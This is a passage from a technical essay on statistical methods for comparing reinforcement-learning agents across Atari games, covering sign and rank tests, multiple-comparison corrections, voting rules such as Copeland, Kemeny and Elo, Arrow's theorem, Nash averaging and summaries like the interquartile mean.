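These counts include the five games that the researchers used for tuning, so the games counted are not quite a random sample. The researchers kept those five separate for choosing settings such as the learning rate and the exploration rate, and wrote that agents should ideally face the test games only once, with no changes to the algorithm afterwards. Good results on tuning games may not carry over to other games, as happened with DISCO, which did reasonably well on the five but dropped sharply on games it had not been designed around.

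Later researchers have used largely the same games for more than a decade. They read each other's per-game tables, keep the ideas that raise scores and drop the ones that don't. Nearly all of the 57 games are now tuning games in the original sense. A new agent's wins are still evidence about those games, but the games can no longer be treated as a random sample that supports conclusions about other games.

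Whether this favours one side depends on the comparison. If both agents come from the same tradition and their developers tuned them equally hard on the same games, much of the advantage may cancel out. But if a team tries 20 versions of its own method on the 57 games and compares the best one with an old baseline at its published settings, the count is biased towards the new method. The sign test can't detect this, because the wins it counts are already biased.

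A new random draw of games would largely solve the problem. The original draw left out 73 eligible games, although some have since joined the usual set. Suppose A would win 70% of the unused games. In a sample of 20, it would need 15 wins for a significant result and would reach that number only 42% of the time. In a sample of 50, it would need 33 wins and would reach that number about 78% of the time. A test on a small new sample would therefore miss many real advantages, but a significant result would support a claim about other games much better than the same result on the familiar 57.

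### Similar games

In a random draw, near-duplicates such as Alien and Ms. Pac-Man are not a problem. A collection with many maze games will tend to produce a sample with many maze games, so the result describes that collection correctly.

The test can mislead when games enter the set in groups, or when the claim is about kinds of game. Suppose the 57 games were 19 kinds with three games each, and an agent that won one game of a kind always won the other two. An agent would then need to win 13 of the 19 kinds to reach 37 wins. If each kind were a coin toss, the chance that one agent or the other did so would be 17%, compared with 3.3% if all 57 games were independent. Real games overlap far less neatly, so the true figure is presumably between the two, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how the set was put together.

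### Twelve games or 120 pairs?

*Endpoint Replay*, from July 2026, uses the sign test differently. The paper introduces an agent that compresses old experience in its replay buffer, the store of past experience from which an agent keeps learning. The standard buffer holds the last million steps, and the new agent needs 10 or 50 times less storage. The researchers ran a one-sided sign test on 120 pairs of runs for each comparison, with ten pairs, matched by seed, on each of 12 games.

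| Compared with | Pairs won, 10 times less storage | Pairs won, 50 times less storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buffer of the same small size | 82 | 80 |
| New method without its asymmetric loss function | 79 | 93 |
| New method with less careful handling of stored actions | 67 | 62 |
| New method with isolated instead of linked memories | 109 | 96 |

If no pairs tied, 70 wins would be enough for significance. Six of the eight results meet that threshold, and the paper reports those six as significant. They would still be significant with a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, which raises the threshold to 75 wins.

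Repeating pairs on the same twelve games can't show what would happen on a thirteenth. Suppose an agent wins all ten pairs on seven games and none on the other five. Counted by pairs, it has won 70 of 120, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. Counted by games, it has won 7 of 12, with a p-value of 0.39. Demšar states explicitly that in comparisons across data sets, the sample size is the number of data sets, however often researchers repeat the training on each.

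Pooling is defensible if the claim is about those 12 games. Each pair of runs gives separate evidence about how a new pair would turn out, and the unequal chances from game to game only make the test conservative. In the imaginary case, the agent wins more than half of the pairs on these games and would do so again. For a claim about Atari games in general, the relevant sample size is the number of games, which is 12.

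An agent can win 82 pairs by winning every pair on eight games and two pairs on a ninth, and winning 8 games out of 12 has a one-sided p-value of 0.19. The count of 109 is much stronger evidence. With only 11 lost pairs, the method can have lost the majority of pairs on at most one game and split them evenly on at most one more. It must have won at least 10 of the 12 games, which is significant however the losses were distributed. For the other counts, a reader has to check the plots of individual games, where the paper shows the result of every seed.

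The researchers chose the 12 games by hand, so even a significance test on them can't support conclusions about other games, which would require a random draw. Five are the Atari-5 set, and the other seven are meant to cover different problems, such as delayed rewards in Pong and unpredictable ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. That is a sensible way to get variety, and there is no sign that it favoured the new method.

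The conclusion of *Endpoint Replay* mostly keeps to what the pooled test supports. It describes performance across twelve Atari environments, whereas the abstract refers more broadly to "the Atari 2600 benchmark". The paper's main claim, that the compressed buffer matches one ten times larger, doesn't rest on the sign test. The new method did better on six games, tied on one and did slightly worse on five. Six wins in 11 untied games is about as even as a result can be, but a sign test can't show that the two methods are equal. Even if the games were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a method that wins anywhere from 23% to 83% of such games.

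### Tests that use the size of the wins

Demšar calls the sign test much weaker than an alternative, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also takes account of how large the differences are. It works as follows:

1. Subtract one method's score from the other's on each data set.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, so that the smallest gets rank 1.
3. Add up the ranks of the wins and, separately, the ranks of the losses.
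4. Call the result significant if the smaller total is below a critical value.

In the decision-tree example, the wins have a rank total of 93 and the losses 12. The smaller total is below 21, the critical value for 14 data sets, so the tuned version is significantly better. The sign test gave a borderline result on the same data because it does not account for the size of the differences, and most of the losses were small.

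The test assumes that differences on separate data sets are comparable, though in Demšar's words "only qualitatively", meaning that a larger difference must count for more than a smaller one, but how much larger it is doesn't matter. This is reasonable for classification accuracy, where every score lies between 0 and 1. It is a problem on Atari, where reward scales differ between games. A gap of 1,000 points on Zaxxon is larger than a gap of 10 points on Boxing in raw points, but smaller on the human-normalised scale, where the 2015 reference scores make the Zaxxon gap 0.11 and the Boxing gap 2.4.

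The choice of scale can decide whether the Wilcoxon test finds a significant difference. Suppose A wins 9 of 12 games. If its three losses are the largest differences in raw points, they have ranks 10, 11 and 12, which add up to 33. With 12 games, the sum must be 13 or less to be significant, so this result is far from significant. If the same three losses are the smallest differences after normalisation, their ranks add up to 6 and the result is significant. The sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 15% either way. A researcher who uses the Wilcoxon test on Atari should therefore fix the scale before seeing the results and explain why a gap on one game should outrank a gap on another.

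The Friedman test avoids this by ranking the agents within each game, so it never compares a gap on one game with a gap on another. It is designed for three or more agents. With $k$ agents, $G$ games and average ranks $R_1, \dots, R_k$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12G}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

With only two agents and no ties, the Friedman statistic simplifies to $(2W-G)^2/G$, the square of the usual normal approximation to the sign test. The Friedman test therefore extends the sign test to more agents. Like the sign test, it does not account for margins and requires a sampling model.

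A significant result means only that the agents are not all equal. Demšar compares four versions of the decision-tree program on 14 data sets, with average ranks of 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14. The Friedman test, in a less conservative version that Demšar prefers, finds a significant difference. But the follow-up Nemenyi test, which compares every pair, requires a gap of 1.25 between average ranks at the 5% level, and the largest gap is 1.18. So some of the versions differ, but there is not enough data to tell which. For five agents on 57 games, the Nemenyi test would require a gap of about 0.81.

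### Why not count only the significant wins?

One can also test each game separately and count only the significant wins, but Demšar argues that this makes the comparison less reliable. If A beat B on each of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly, its count of significant wins would be zero. Each win alone could be luck, but A can't have been lucky all 1,000 times.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale to the agent from the earlier example with a 60% chance on every game. With five runs per game, its expected 41 wins out of 57 have a sign-test p-value of 0.1%. Counting only significant results discards most of this evidence, leaving about four wins against perhaps one loss, with a p-value of 38%.

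A count of significant wins can also be too high, as with the false wins between identical agents described earlier. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) simulated 100 data sets on which two algorithms were equally good, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. In 96% of the repetitions, at least one data set showed a significant advantage.

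Corrections for many tests address this. Holm's procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni adjustment and needs no further assumptions. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 5%/57, the next with 5%/56 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The chance of wrongly naming even one game is then at most 5%. Researchers who can accept a few errors can instead control the share of their claims that are false. Dror and colleagues consider this more suitable as the number of data sets grows, while Demšar thinks it less suitable for comparing algorithms because someone has to decide what share is acceptable.

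### How many games does A really win?

Identifying the games on which A is truly better is harder than saying how many there are. Dror and colleagues separate the two tasks, and for the count they use partial conjunction testing, a method by Benjamini and Heller. It gives a lower bound on the number of wins, such as "A is truly better on at least 18 of these 57 games", with at most a 5% chance that the bound is too high.

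The method starts with a p-value for each of $N$ data sets, from a test of whether A is better there. It then asks whether A is better on at least one, at least two, and so on. To test "at least $u$", suppose the claim is false. A is then better on at most $u-1$ data sets, so on at least $N-u+1$ of them it has no advantage. The method therefore sets aside the $u-1$ smallest p-values and checks whether the remaining ones are still too small to be luck. With the p-values in increasing order $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(N)}$, there are two ways to check:

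$$p^{u/N}_{\text{Bonferroni}} = (N-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

$$p^{u/N}_{\text{Fisher}} = P\left(\chi^2_{2(N-u+1)} \ge -2\sum_{i=u}^{N}\ln p_{(i)}\right)$$

The Bonferroni version uses only the smallest of the remaining p-values. The Fisher version combines all of them by summing their logarithms, then compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. The answer is the largest $u$ for which the test for $u$ and every earlier test give a combined p-value at or below 5%.

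One of the paper's examples compares Mate and Redshift, two programs that analyse the grammar of sentences, on seven kinds of text. Mate scored higher on all seven. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

| Kind of text | p-value | Claim tested | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News magazine | 0.0046 | at least 1 | 0.032 | 0.0003 |
| Newswire | 0.0376 | at least 2 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
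| Web text | 0.0823 | at least 3 | 0.41 | 0.012 |
| Telephone conversations | 0.0912 | at least 4 | 0.36 | 0.024 |
| Pivot text | 0.0969 | at least 5 | 0.29 | 0.045 |
| Broadcast conversations | 0.0979 | at least 6 | 0.20 | 0.083 |
| Broadcast news | 0.1662 | at least 7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Counting significant results gives Mate two wins. The Bonferroni version gives a lower bound of only one, but the Fisher version gives five. If Mate were better on fewer than five kinds of text, it would have no advantage on at least three, and three such p-values would rarely all be as low as 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662. They are significant when combined, though none is significant alone. Mate is therefore better on at least five kinds of text, but Holm's procedure can identify only one of them, news magazines.

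The Fisher version requires independent results. When Dror and colleagues made two thirds of the data sets correlated in a second simulation, the Fisher version's error rate rose from 2% to 23%, while the Bonferroni version's stayed just under 5%. Separate training runs provide this independence for a fixed list of Atari games, as they do for the sign test.

For example, suppose agents A and B are each run five times on each of 57 games. A is truly better on 20 games, and on these all five of its runs beat all five of B's. A test that ranks the ten runs gives each of these games a one-sided p-value of 1/252, or about 0.004, the lowest possible with five runs per agent. On the other 37 games the agents are equal, and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

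| Method | Games credited to A |
|---|---|
| Higher score wins | about 38 |
| Significant at 5% | 22 |
| Partial conjunction, Fisher | at least 18 |
| Partial conjunction, Bonferroni | at least 0 |
| True number | 20 |

The plain count includes about half of the games on which the agents are equal. The significant count includes two games by luck. The Fisher version comes closest to the true number without exceeding it, but Holm's procedure would identify none of the 18 because its first threshold is 5%/57, or 0.0009. The Bonferroni version fails for the same reason. With this rank test, either method would need at least seven runs per agent on each game to count a single win, even if one agent won every run on every game.

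### Counting the losses too

A partial conjunction bound counts advantages in one direction, so its p-values must be one-sided, which is easy to get wrong. Dror and colleagues also compare two programs that label words with their parts of speech, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, in 23 languages. By the Fisher version of the bound, MIMICK is better in at least 16 languages, but in the paper's own table it scores higher in only 13. Holm's procedure identifies six languages as wins for MIMICK, including Tamil, Basque and Indonesian, where it scored lower. The p-values evidently measured a difference in either direction, so the analysis counted some of MIMICK's losses as wins.

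*Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller and Solari, 2023) gives a method for counting wins and losses together. For each comparison, it picks the side that the data favour and adjusts the one-sided p-value to account for that choice. It then applies a related bounding method to the adjusted values, which gives a minimum number of wins and a minimum number of losses, with at most a 5% chance that either minimum is too high. On 57 games, it might show that A is better on at least 18 and B on at least 6. A would then be better on at most 51, with 33 games undecided.

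This is probably the closest valid equivalent of a win–loss record. It can also establish that the better agent depends on the game, which a plain count can't, because two equal agents would each win some games by luck. Heller and Solari have medicine in mind, where it matters whether a treatment that helps most groups of patients harms some of them.

The guarantee still depends on the p-value for each game, and Atari scores can make those p-values unreliable. Heller and Solari's main method requires independent results and well-behaved test statistics. For a comparison of two means, normally distributed scores with equal spreads meet the second condition, but two agents often have very different spreads on the same game. The erratic agent described earlier scores 100 in nine runs out of ten and 20,000 in the tenth, while its rival always scores about 1,000. In 59% of experiments with five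 runs each, the erratic agent never gets its high score. A t-test would then find, with near certainty, that the rival has the higher mean, although the rival's true mean is less than half the erratic agent's. A test based on ranks would also favour the rival, but correctly, because it measures which agent tends to score higher when one run of each is compared. Researchers therefore have to decide what winning a game means before they use any of these methods to count wins.

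## What happens when more than two agents are ranked by games won?

With two agents, a single win count shows which one leads. Five agents form ten pairs, and the ten win counts may not produce a single consistent ranking. In the original ALE paper, by Bellemare and colleagues, they do. The table gives all ten records as games won and lost by the agent at the left of each row.

| | RAM | Basic | LSH | DISCO |
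|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASS | 29–20 | 32–18 | 36–17 | 48–5 |
| RAM | | 25–22 | 36–15 | 41–9 |
| Basic | | | 34–18 | 39–13 |
| LSH | | | | 33–17 |

The agents rank in the order BASS, RAM, Basic, LSH, DISCO, because each has a winning record against every agent after it. The order is less secure in some places than in others. RAM and Basic would have swapped places if two of the games RAM won against Basic had gone the other way, but Basic would have passed BASS only if eight of its losses to BASS had been wins. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) proves a general version of this arithmetic. If a developer can push a method to first place on chosen data sets, the method gains exactly one win over a rival for each of those data sets where it used to lose to that rival.

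### Three games that produce a cycle

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating each game as a voter whose ballot ranks the agents by score. Researchers can then use social choice theory, which studies how to combine many rankings into one, but they also face a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. Here are the ballots for three of the agents above on three of the 55 games.

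| Game | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | LSH (987) | RAM (943) | BASS (860) |
| Boxing | RAM (44) | BASS (16) | LSH (10) |
| H.E.R.O. | BASS (6,459) | LSH (3,836) | RAM (3,281) |

LSH beats RAM, RAM beats BASS, and BASS beats LSH, each by two games to one. Whichever agent is ranked first, another agent has beaten it on most of the games. Averages can't produce such a cycle, because if A's average is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's.

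Cycles are not very common. If every order of three agents were equally likely on each game, a cycle would occur 5.6% of the time with three games and about 9% of the time with a large number of games. The chance grows with the number of agents and shrinks when some agents are clearly better than others.

The possibility still matters to anyone who combines results from different papers. Suppose A beats B on 40 of 57 games, and B beats C on 40 of the same 57. The two sets of 40 must share at least 23 games, and on those A beats C. On the other 34 games C could be ahead, so A might lose to C, 23 games to 34. A reader can be sure that A beats C on most games only if the two counts add up to at least 86, for example 43 wins each.

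### Copeland voting and the Kemeny ranking

Let $N(a,b)$ be the number of games on which agent $a$ outscores agent $b$. Copeland's rule gives an agent one point for every other agent it beats on more games than it loses, and half a point for every tie:

$$C(a) = \big|\{b : N(a,b) > N(b,a)\}\big| + \tfrac{1}{2}\big|\{b \ne a : N(a,b) = N(b,a)\}\big|$$

Under Copeland's rule, the five ALE agents get 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. In the three-game cycle, each agent gets one point, so all three tie. An agent with a winning record against every other agent, known as a Condorcet winner, always comes first under this rule. However, adding a duplicate agent can change the ranking. If we enter an exact copy of LSH in the three-game contest, BASS beats both copies and takes the lead with two points, although no agent's game scores have changed.

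The Kemeny ranking is the order that agrees with the most individual results. An order's score is the sum of $N(a,b)$ over all pairs in which it places $a$ above $b$, and the Kemeny ranking is the order with the highest score. It also minimises the total Kendall-tau distance to the orders given by the individual games, where the distance between two orders is the number of pairs they arrange differently. For the five ALE agents, the order in the table scores 353, and the runner-up, with RAM and Basic swapped, scores 350. In the three-game cycle, three of the six possible orders tie with a score of 5, and the other three score 4.

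The Kemeny ranking also puts a Condorcet winner first, and it has a statistical justification. Suppose that each game shows a noisy copy of a single true order, and that a copy becomes less likely by a constant factor with each pair of agents it reverses. Under these assumptions, known as the Mallows model, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true order. Its drawback is that it becomes hard to compute as agents are added, because 8 agents have 40,320 possible orders and 20 agents have more than two billion billion.

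### Elo ratings fitted to games won

Elo ratings give each agent a number, $\theta$, and predict how often $a$ beats $b$ from the difference:

$$\hat{p}_{ab} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\theta_b - \theta_a)/400}}$$

Each Atari game on which $a$ outscores $b$ counts as a win for $a$, and a program finds the ratings that best fit all the results. A 400-point lead means predicted odds of ten to one. In the data of Lanctot and colleagues, Rainbow is rated 424 points above DQN, so the formula predicts that Rainbow will outscore DQN on 92% of games.

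*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that when Elo ratings are fitted as well as possible, each agent's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. An agent's predicted total rises with its rating, so when all the agents have played all the games, Elo ranks them by their total head-to-head wins. With $m$ agents, $G$ games and no ties, an agent with $T$ head-to-head wins has an average rank of $m - T/G$. Elo ratings and average ranks therefore give the same order on a complete table and differ only in the spacing between agents.

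Total wins can conflict with head-to-head results. Lanctot and colleagues give an example with five events and three agents.

| Number of events | Order of finish |
|---|---|
| 2 | C, A, B |
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 1 | B, C, A |

C beats both A and B by three events to two, so C is the Condorcet winner. But A beats B by four to one, so A and C each have six wins in total. Elo rates A and C equally, while Copeland and Kemeny both rank C first.

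Elo ratings also depend on which other agents are in the table. If we add a copy of B to this example, A gains four more wins and C only three, so A moves ahead of C. A research group could produce this effect unintentionally by including several versions of an old agent that its new agent beats by a wide margin.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer method, also gives each agent a rating but fits the ratings differently. As *Active Evaluation of General Agents* describes it, the method minimises a smooth version of the Kendall-tau distance by gradient descent, which means adjusting the ratings in small steps that reduce the error. With the usual S-shaped curve, the quantity to minimise is

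$$L(\theta) = \sum_{g}\ \sum_{a \text{ above } b \text{ in } g} \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\theta_a - \theta_b)/\tau}}$$

Each term is close to 0 when the ratings agree with the result and close to 1 when they don't. If $\tau$ is very small, $L$ counts disagreements, which the Kemeny ranking minimises. A larger $\tau$ makes the curve smooth enough for gradient descent, which avoids trying every order.

The ratings that minimize $L$ never place another agent above a Condorcet winner, an agent that beats each rival on most games. When such an agent's rating rises, more terms of $L$ shrink than grow, whatever the other agents' ratings, so $L$ keeps falling until the rating reaches the top of the allowed range. Elo has no such guarantee because its logarithmic penalty for a loss to a much lower-rated agent has no upper limit, whereas a single result adds at most 1 to $L$.

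### Nine voting rules on 54 games

Lanctot and colleagues took the scores of eight agents on 54 games from the Rainbow paper and applied nine voting rules to them. Rainbow was the Condorcet winner, and all nine rules put it first. The Rainbow paper varies the start of each game with either a period of forced inaction or actions taken from human players. The rules gave the same rankings for both sets of scores.

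The rules' rankings differed mainly in where they placed A3C, the only one of the eight agents that isn't a relative of DQN. Lanctot and colleagues then added a human and a random player, using reference scores from the Agent57 paper, and the human's rank varied far more from rule to rule.

| Rule | A3C's place among 8 | Human's place among 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most first places | 2nd | 1st |
| Most top-three places | 4th | 3rd |
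| Most head-to-head wins in total | 5th | 6th |
| Copeland | tied for 4th | 7th |

The human had the best score on 19 games, and Rainbow, the next best, on 11. Yet six of the eight learning agents beat the human on a majority of games. Human play therefore ranks first by number of first places, which is what papers count when they count the bold figures in a table, but seventh by Copeland's rule. Counting first places favors a player who is far ahead on some games and mediocre on the rest, while Copeland's rule favors one who is usually a little better than each rival. Both rankings are accurate summaries of the same table, so a paper needs to state which rule it used.

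Lanctot and colleagues were surprised that no two of the 54 games ranked the eight agents in the same order. This shows that the games don't share one common ranking, but it is weaker evidence of variety than it sounds. Eight agents can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so 54 random rankings would contain a repeat only about 3.5% of the time.

Adding the human to the ranking also reversed the order of two other agents, although no agent's scores had changed. A version of Double DQN with prioritised replay had come first on 6 games, and a version with a "dueling" network on 5. The human took first place on three of the games that the prioritised version had won, leaving that version with 3 while the dueling version still had 5.

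### What Arrow's theorem forbids

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based on orders can entirely avoid this kind of problem. Suppose there are at least three agents, and we want a rule that turns every possible set of per-game orders into one overall order. We ask for two things:

1. If one agent outscores another on every game, it should stand above it in the overall order.
2. The overall order of two agents should depend only on how the games order those two, and not on any third agent.

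The only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which the overall order always matches the order in one particular game. For example, ranking all agents by their Pong scores would meet both conditions, but it would ignore every other game.

Deciding each pair by majority meets both conditions, but it produces no order when the majorities form a cycle. Copeland, Kemeny, Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization always produce an order, possibly with ties, but they violate the second condition. Adding a new agent can then change the order of two old ones, as adding the copy of B did to A and C under Elo.

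The theorem doesn't apply to two agents, so it is no objection to an ordinary win count. With more agents, it concerns rules that must handle every conceivable set of results, so a particular table can still be unambiguous. The five ALE agents, for example, have a clear majority order. In practice, it is best to print all the pairwise records, because if they contain no cycle, there is an order that agrees with every one of them.

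The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that return something other than an order. Lanctot and colleagues favour a method called maximal lotteries, which assigns each agent a probability, chosen so that no other agent or mixture of agents would beat the resulting mixture on average. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1. In the three-game cycle, LSH, RAM and BASS get one third each, which is a fair description of the evidence. Here is how the method compares with some of the rules above.

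| Rule | Puts a Condorcet winner first | Unaffected by near-duplicate agents | Same winner on two sets of games stays the winner when they are merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most first places | no | no | yes |
| Most head-to-head wins in total | no | no | yes |
| Copeland | yes | no | no |
| Kemeny | yes | no | no |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes |

The last column matters if someone divides the games into easy and hard ones. Under Copeland's rule, an agent could in principle come first in both groups but not overall. No rule that always names a definite winner can have a "yes" in both the first and the last column. The middle column applies only narrowly, because two agents count as "near-duplicates" only if no third agent finishes between them on any game. Two variants of DQN would rarely meet that condition on 57 games.

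Using scores is another way to avoid Arrow's theorem, which covers only rules that use orders alone. The mean human-normalised score meets both of Arrow's conditions as long as the reference scores stay fixed, but it needs an exchange rate between games. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) points out that adding up scores assumes a strong result on one task can make up for a poor result on another. Without an exchange rate, a rule has to ignore each game's units. If it also meets the second condition, it can compare two agents only by which of them scored higher on each game, as a win count does, so the theorem applies again.

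Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied Arrow's argument to benchmarks with many tasks. *Metritocracy* (2025) summarises their finding as a trade-off between diversity and sensitivity. The more the rankings of systems differ from task to task, the more easily the overall ranking shifts in response to changes that ought to be irrelevant. This is awkward for Atari, because Bellemare and colleagues gave variety as one reason for testing agents on its games.

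### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues had a different complaint, that duplicate tasks distort an evaluation. They illustrate it with three agents and three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 |

Adding a fourth task, a minor variant of the third, changes the averages to 84 for A, 85 for B and 88 for C, which reverses the order. The win count between A and C also shifts towards C, from 2–1 in A's favour to 2–2.

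Their remedy, Nash averaging, turns the table into a game between two players. One picks agents and wants a high score, and the other picks tasks and wants a low one. Both may spread their choice over several options. With $s_{a,g}$ for the normalised score of agent $a$ on task $g$, they play

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ \sum_{a}\sum_{g} p_a\, q_g\, s_{a,g}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the shares they give to each agent and each task. At the solution, called a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing the shares. Each agent's rating is its average score under the equilibrium weights $q$. If there are several equilibria, the method takes the one that spreads the weights most evenly.

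In the small example, the equilibrium puts about 70% of the weight on task 1, 30% on task 3 and none on task 2. A and C tie with 85.06, just ahead of B with 85. An exact copy of task 3 would split the 30% with the original and leave every rating unchanged, because a player who can already pick a task gains nothing from a second copy of it. Duplicate agents don't change the ratings either, for the same reason. On Atari, this protection against duplicates is only approximate, because games like Alien and Ms. Pac-Man have closely correlated scores but aren't exact copies.

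The example also shows the method's weakness. Task 2 was A's best result, but it gets no weight because the player who picks tasks is an adversary and puts the weight on whatever the leading agents do worst.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, and four of the games (Double Dunk, Centipede, Private Eye and Asterix) received 95% of the weight. The human tied for first place with four learning agents. They took this to suggest that agents had not yet surpassed humans, and only seemed to because the ALE has too many games that suit agents.

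The imbalance they describe was real, but the tie is weak evidence for it. At an equilibrium, all agents with a positive share have equal ratings by construction, so the method would produce a tie among them even if they played very differently. The result is also out of date, because Agent57 later outscored the human reference on all 57 games, and an agent ahead on every game has a higher average under any weights.

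Lanctot and colleagues found that the outcome of Nash averaging depends heavily on which agents take part. With the eight agents from the Rainbow paper, all the weight went to Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture, and four agents tied for first. After they added the human and the random player, the weight moved to Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout, Gopher and Asterix, and the human replaced the dueling agent in the tie. The method also needs normalised scores, because with raw scores all the weight would go to Skiing, where every agent's score is a large negative number.

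Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to weight the tasks differently, and that a slight change in the data can make the equilibrium jump. Nash averaging is useful for finding the games on which a group of agents is most vulnerable, but when used as an overall ranking, it discards more than 90% of the games.

### The 2026 comparison of ranking methods

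*Active Evaluation of General Agents* tested how quickly different methods reach a good ranking when each result takes resources to obtain. The researchers used the published means and standard deviations of scores for eight players, including a human and a random player, on 57 games. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method received one simulated score for each of two agents on one game and updated its ranking.

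The study measures error against a reference ranking. For the top three agents, the formula is

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{5}{7}\,(\text{share of the top three missed}) + \tfrac{2}{7}\,(\text{share of pairs among the true top three in the wrong order})$$

Naming one wrong agent therefore gives an error of at least 0.238. The table gives the error averaged over all rounds. The middle column uses all eight agents, so its error is the share of pairs in the wrong order. The last column comes from an experiment with artificial data. "Batch" means that the method refits its ranking to all the results so far.

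| Method | Atari, top three | Atari, all eight | Artificial data, top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Batch Elo | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Batch Copeland | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Averaging normalised scores | 0.242 | 0.260 | 0.003 |

On Atari, averaging did about as badly as a method that gets one of the top three agents wrong in every round. Across all eight agents, it put about 7 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. Nash averaging did almost as badly on the top three, with an error of 0.241. On the artificial data, however, averaging was one of the two best methods. The paper concludes that evaluators should be careful when combining scores from different tasks.

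The choice of reference ranking is a simpler explanation. Nobody knows the true order of the eight Atari players, so the researchers used the order with the smallest average Kendall-tau distance to the 57 per-game orders, which is the Kemeny ranking. Soft Condorcet Optimization minimises a smooth version of that distance. Averaging estimates a different order, that of the mean normalised scores, and if the two orders differ, its error will not reach zero however much data it has. If the researchers had used the order of the means as their reference, averaging would eventually have matched it and the voting methods might not have. The 0.242 is therefore mostly a measure of the difference between two definitions of "best". Even the comparison between Soft Condorcet Optimization and Elo, which both use only wins and losses, favours the method whose target is closer to the reference.

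The paper supports its choice with a simulation of 1,000 sets of per-game orders, generated as noisy copies of a known true order. The Kemeny ranking recovered the true order every time. With more noise, the true order was among the best-scoring orders in 82% of the sets. This is good evidence if the orders on Atari games are also noisy copies of one true order. But 15 of the 57 games disagree with the reference on at least 8 of the 28 pairs of agents, and some of that disagreement is probably systematic, since agents that explore well have an advantage on particular games. The simulation also used normally distributed scores, for which the agent with the higher mean always wins more than half of the individual comparisons. It therefore could not produce the erratic agents described earlier, which have the higher mean but usually lose.

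Ranking methods can be tested without a reference ranking by checking how well they predict results that weren't used to build the ranking. Lanctot and colleagues did this for human players of Diplomacy, a board game for seven. They built rankings from about 28,000 games and checked how well each one predicted the order of finish in 3,000 others, over 50 random splits. Copeland's rule made the fewest errors and did significantly better than Elo. Neither study reports a similar test for Atari, in which each method would rank the agents on some of the games and predict their order on the rest.

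## Which other summaries carry guarantees, and of what?

Win counts and most voting rules use only which agent scored higher on each game. The usual alternatives also use how much higher, and researchers can put an interval around each one to show how much it might change if they trained the agents again. Agarwal and colleagues describe the alternatives that papers now use most. To see how these differ, suppose someone trains agents A and B twice on each of six games and gets these human-normalised scores.

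| Game | A's two runs | B's two runs | Share of pairings A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.9, 1.1 | 0.8, 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.4, 1.8 | 1.1, 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.0, 2.4 | 1.7, 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4.0, 6.0 | 5.0, 15.0 | 0.25 |

A has the higher mean on games 2 to 5, so it wins by four games to two.

### Six summaries of the same scores

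Let $x_{g,n}$ be an agent's normalised score in run $n$ on game $g$, with $G$ games and $N$ runs per game. The mean and the median both first average the runs on each game. The mean then averages these per-game averages, while the median takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two if $G$ is even.

The interquartile mean (IQM) instead pools all $GN$ runs, sorts them from lowest to highest, throws away the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest:

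$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{GN}\sum_{i=GN/4+1}^{3GN/4} x_{(i)}$$

A has twelve runs, so its IQM is the average of the middle six: 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.0.

The optimality gap measures how far runs fall short of a target $\gamma$, which is usually 1, the human reference. Scores above the target earn nothing extra, and a lower gap is better:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{GN}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\ \gamma - x_{g,n})$$

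A performance profile is a curve instead of a number. For every threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that scored above it:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{GN}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{g,n} > \tau]$$

Finally, the probability of improvement compares every run of A with every run of B on the same game and averages over the games:

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S(x_{A,g,i},\, x_{B,g,j})$$

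where $S$ is 1 if A's run scored higher, ½ if the two tied and 0 otherwise. Here are the results for the six games.

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.73 | 2.48 |
| Median | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| IQM | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 |
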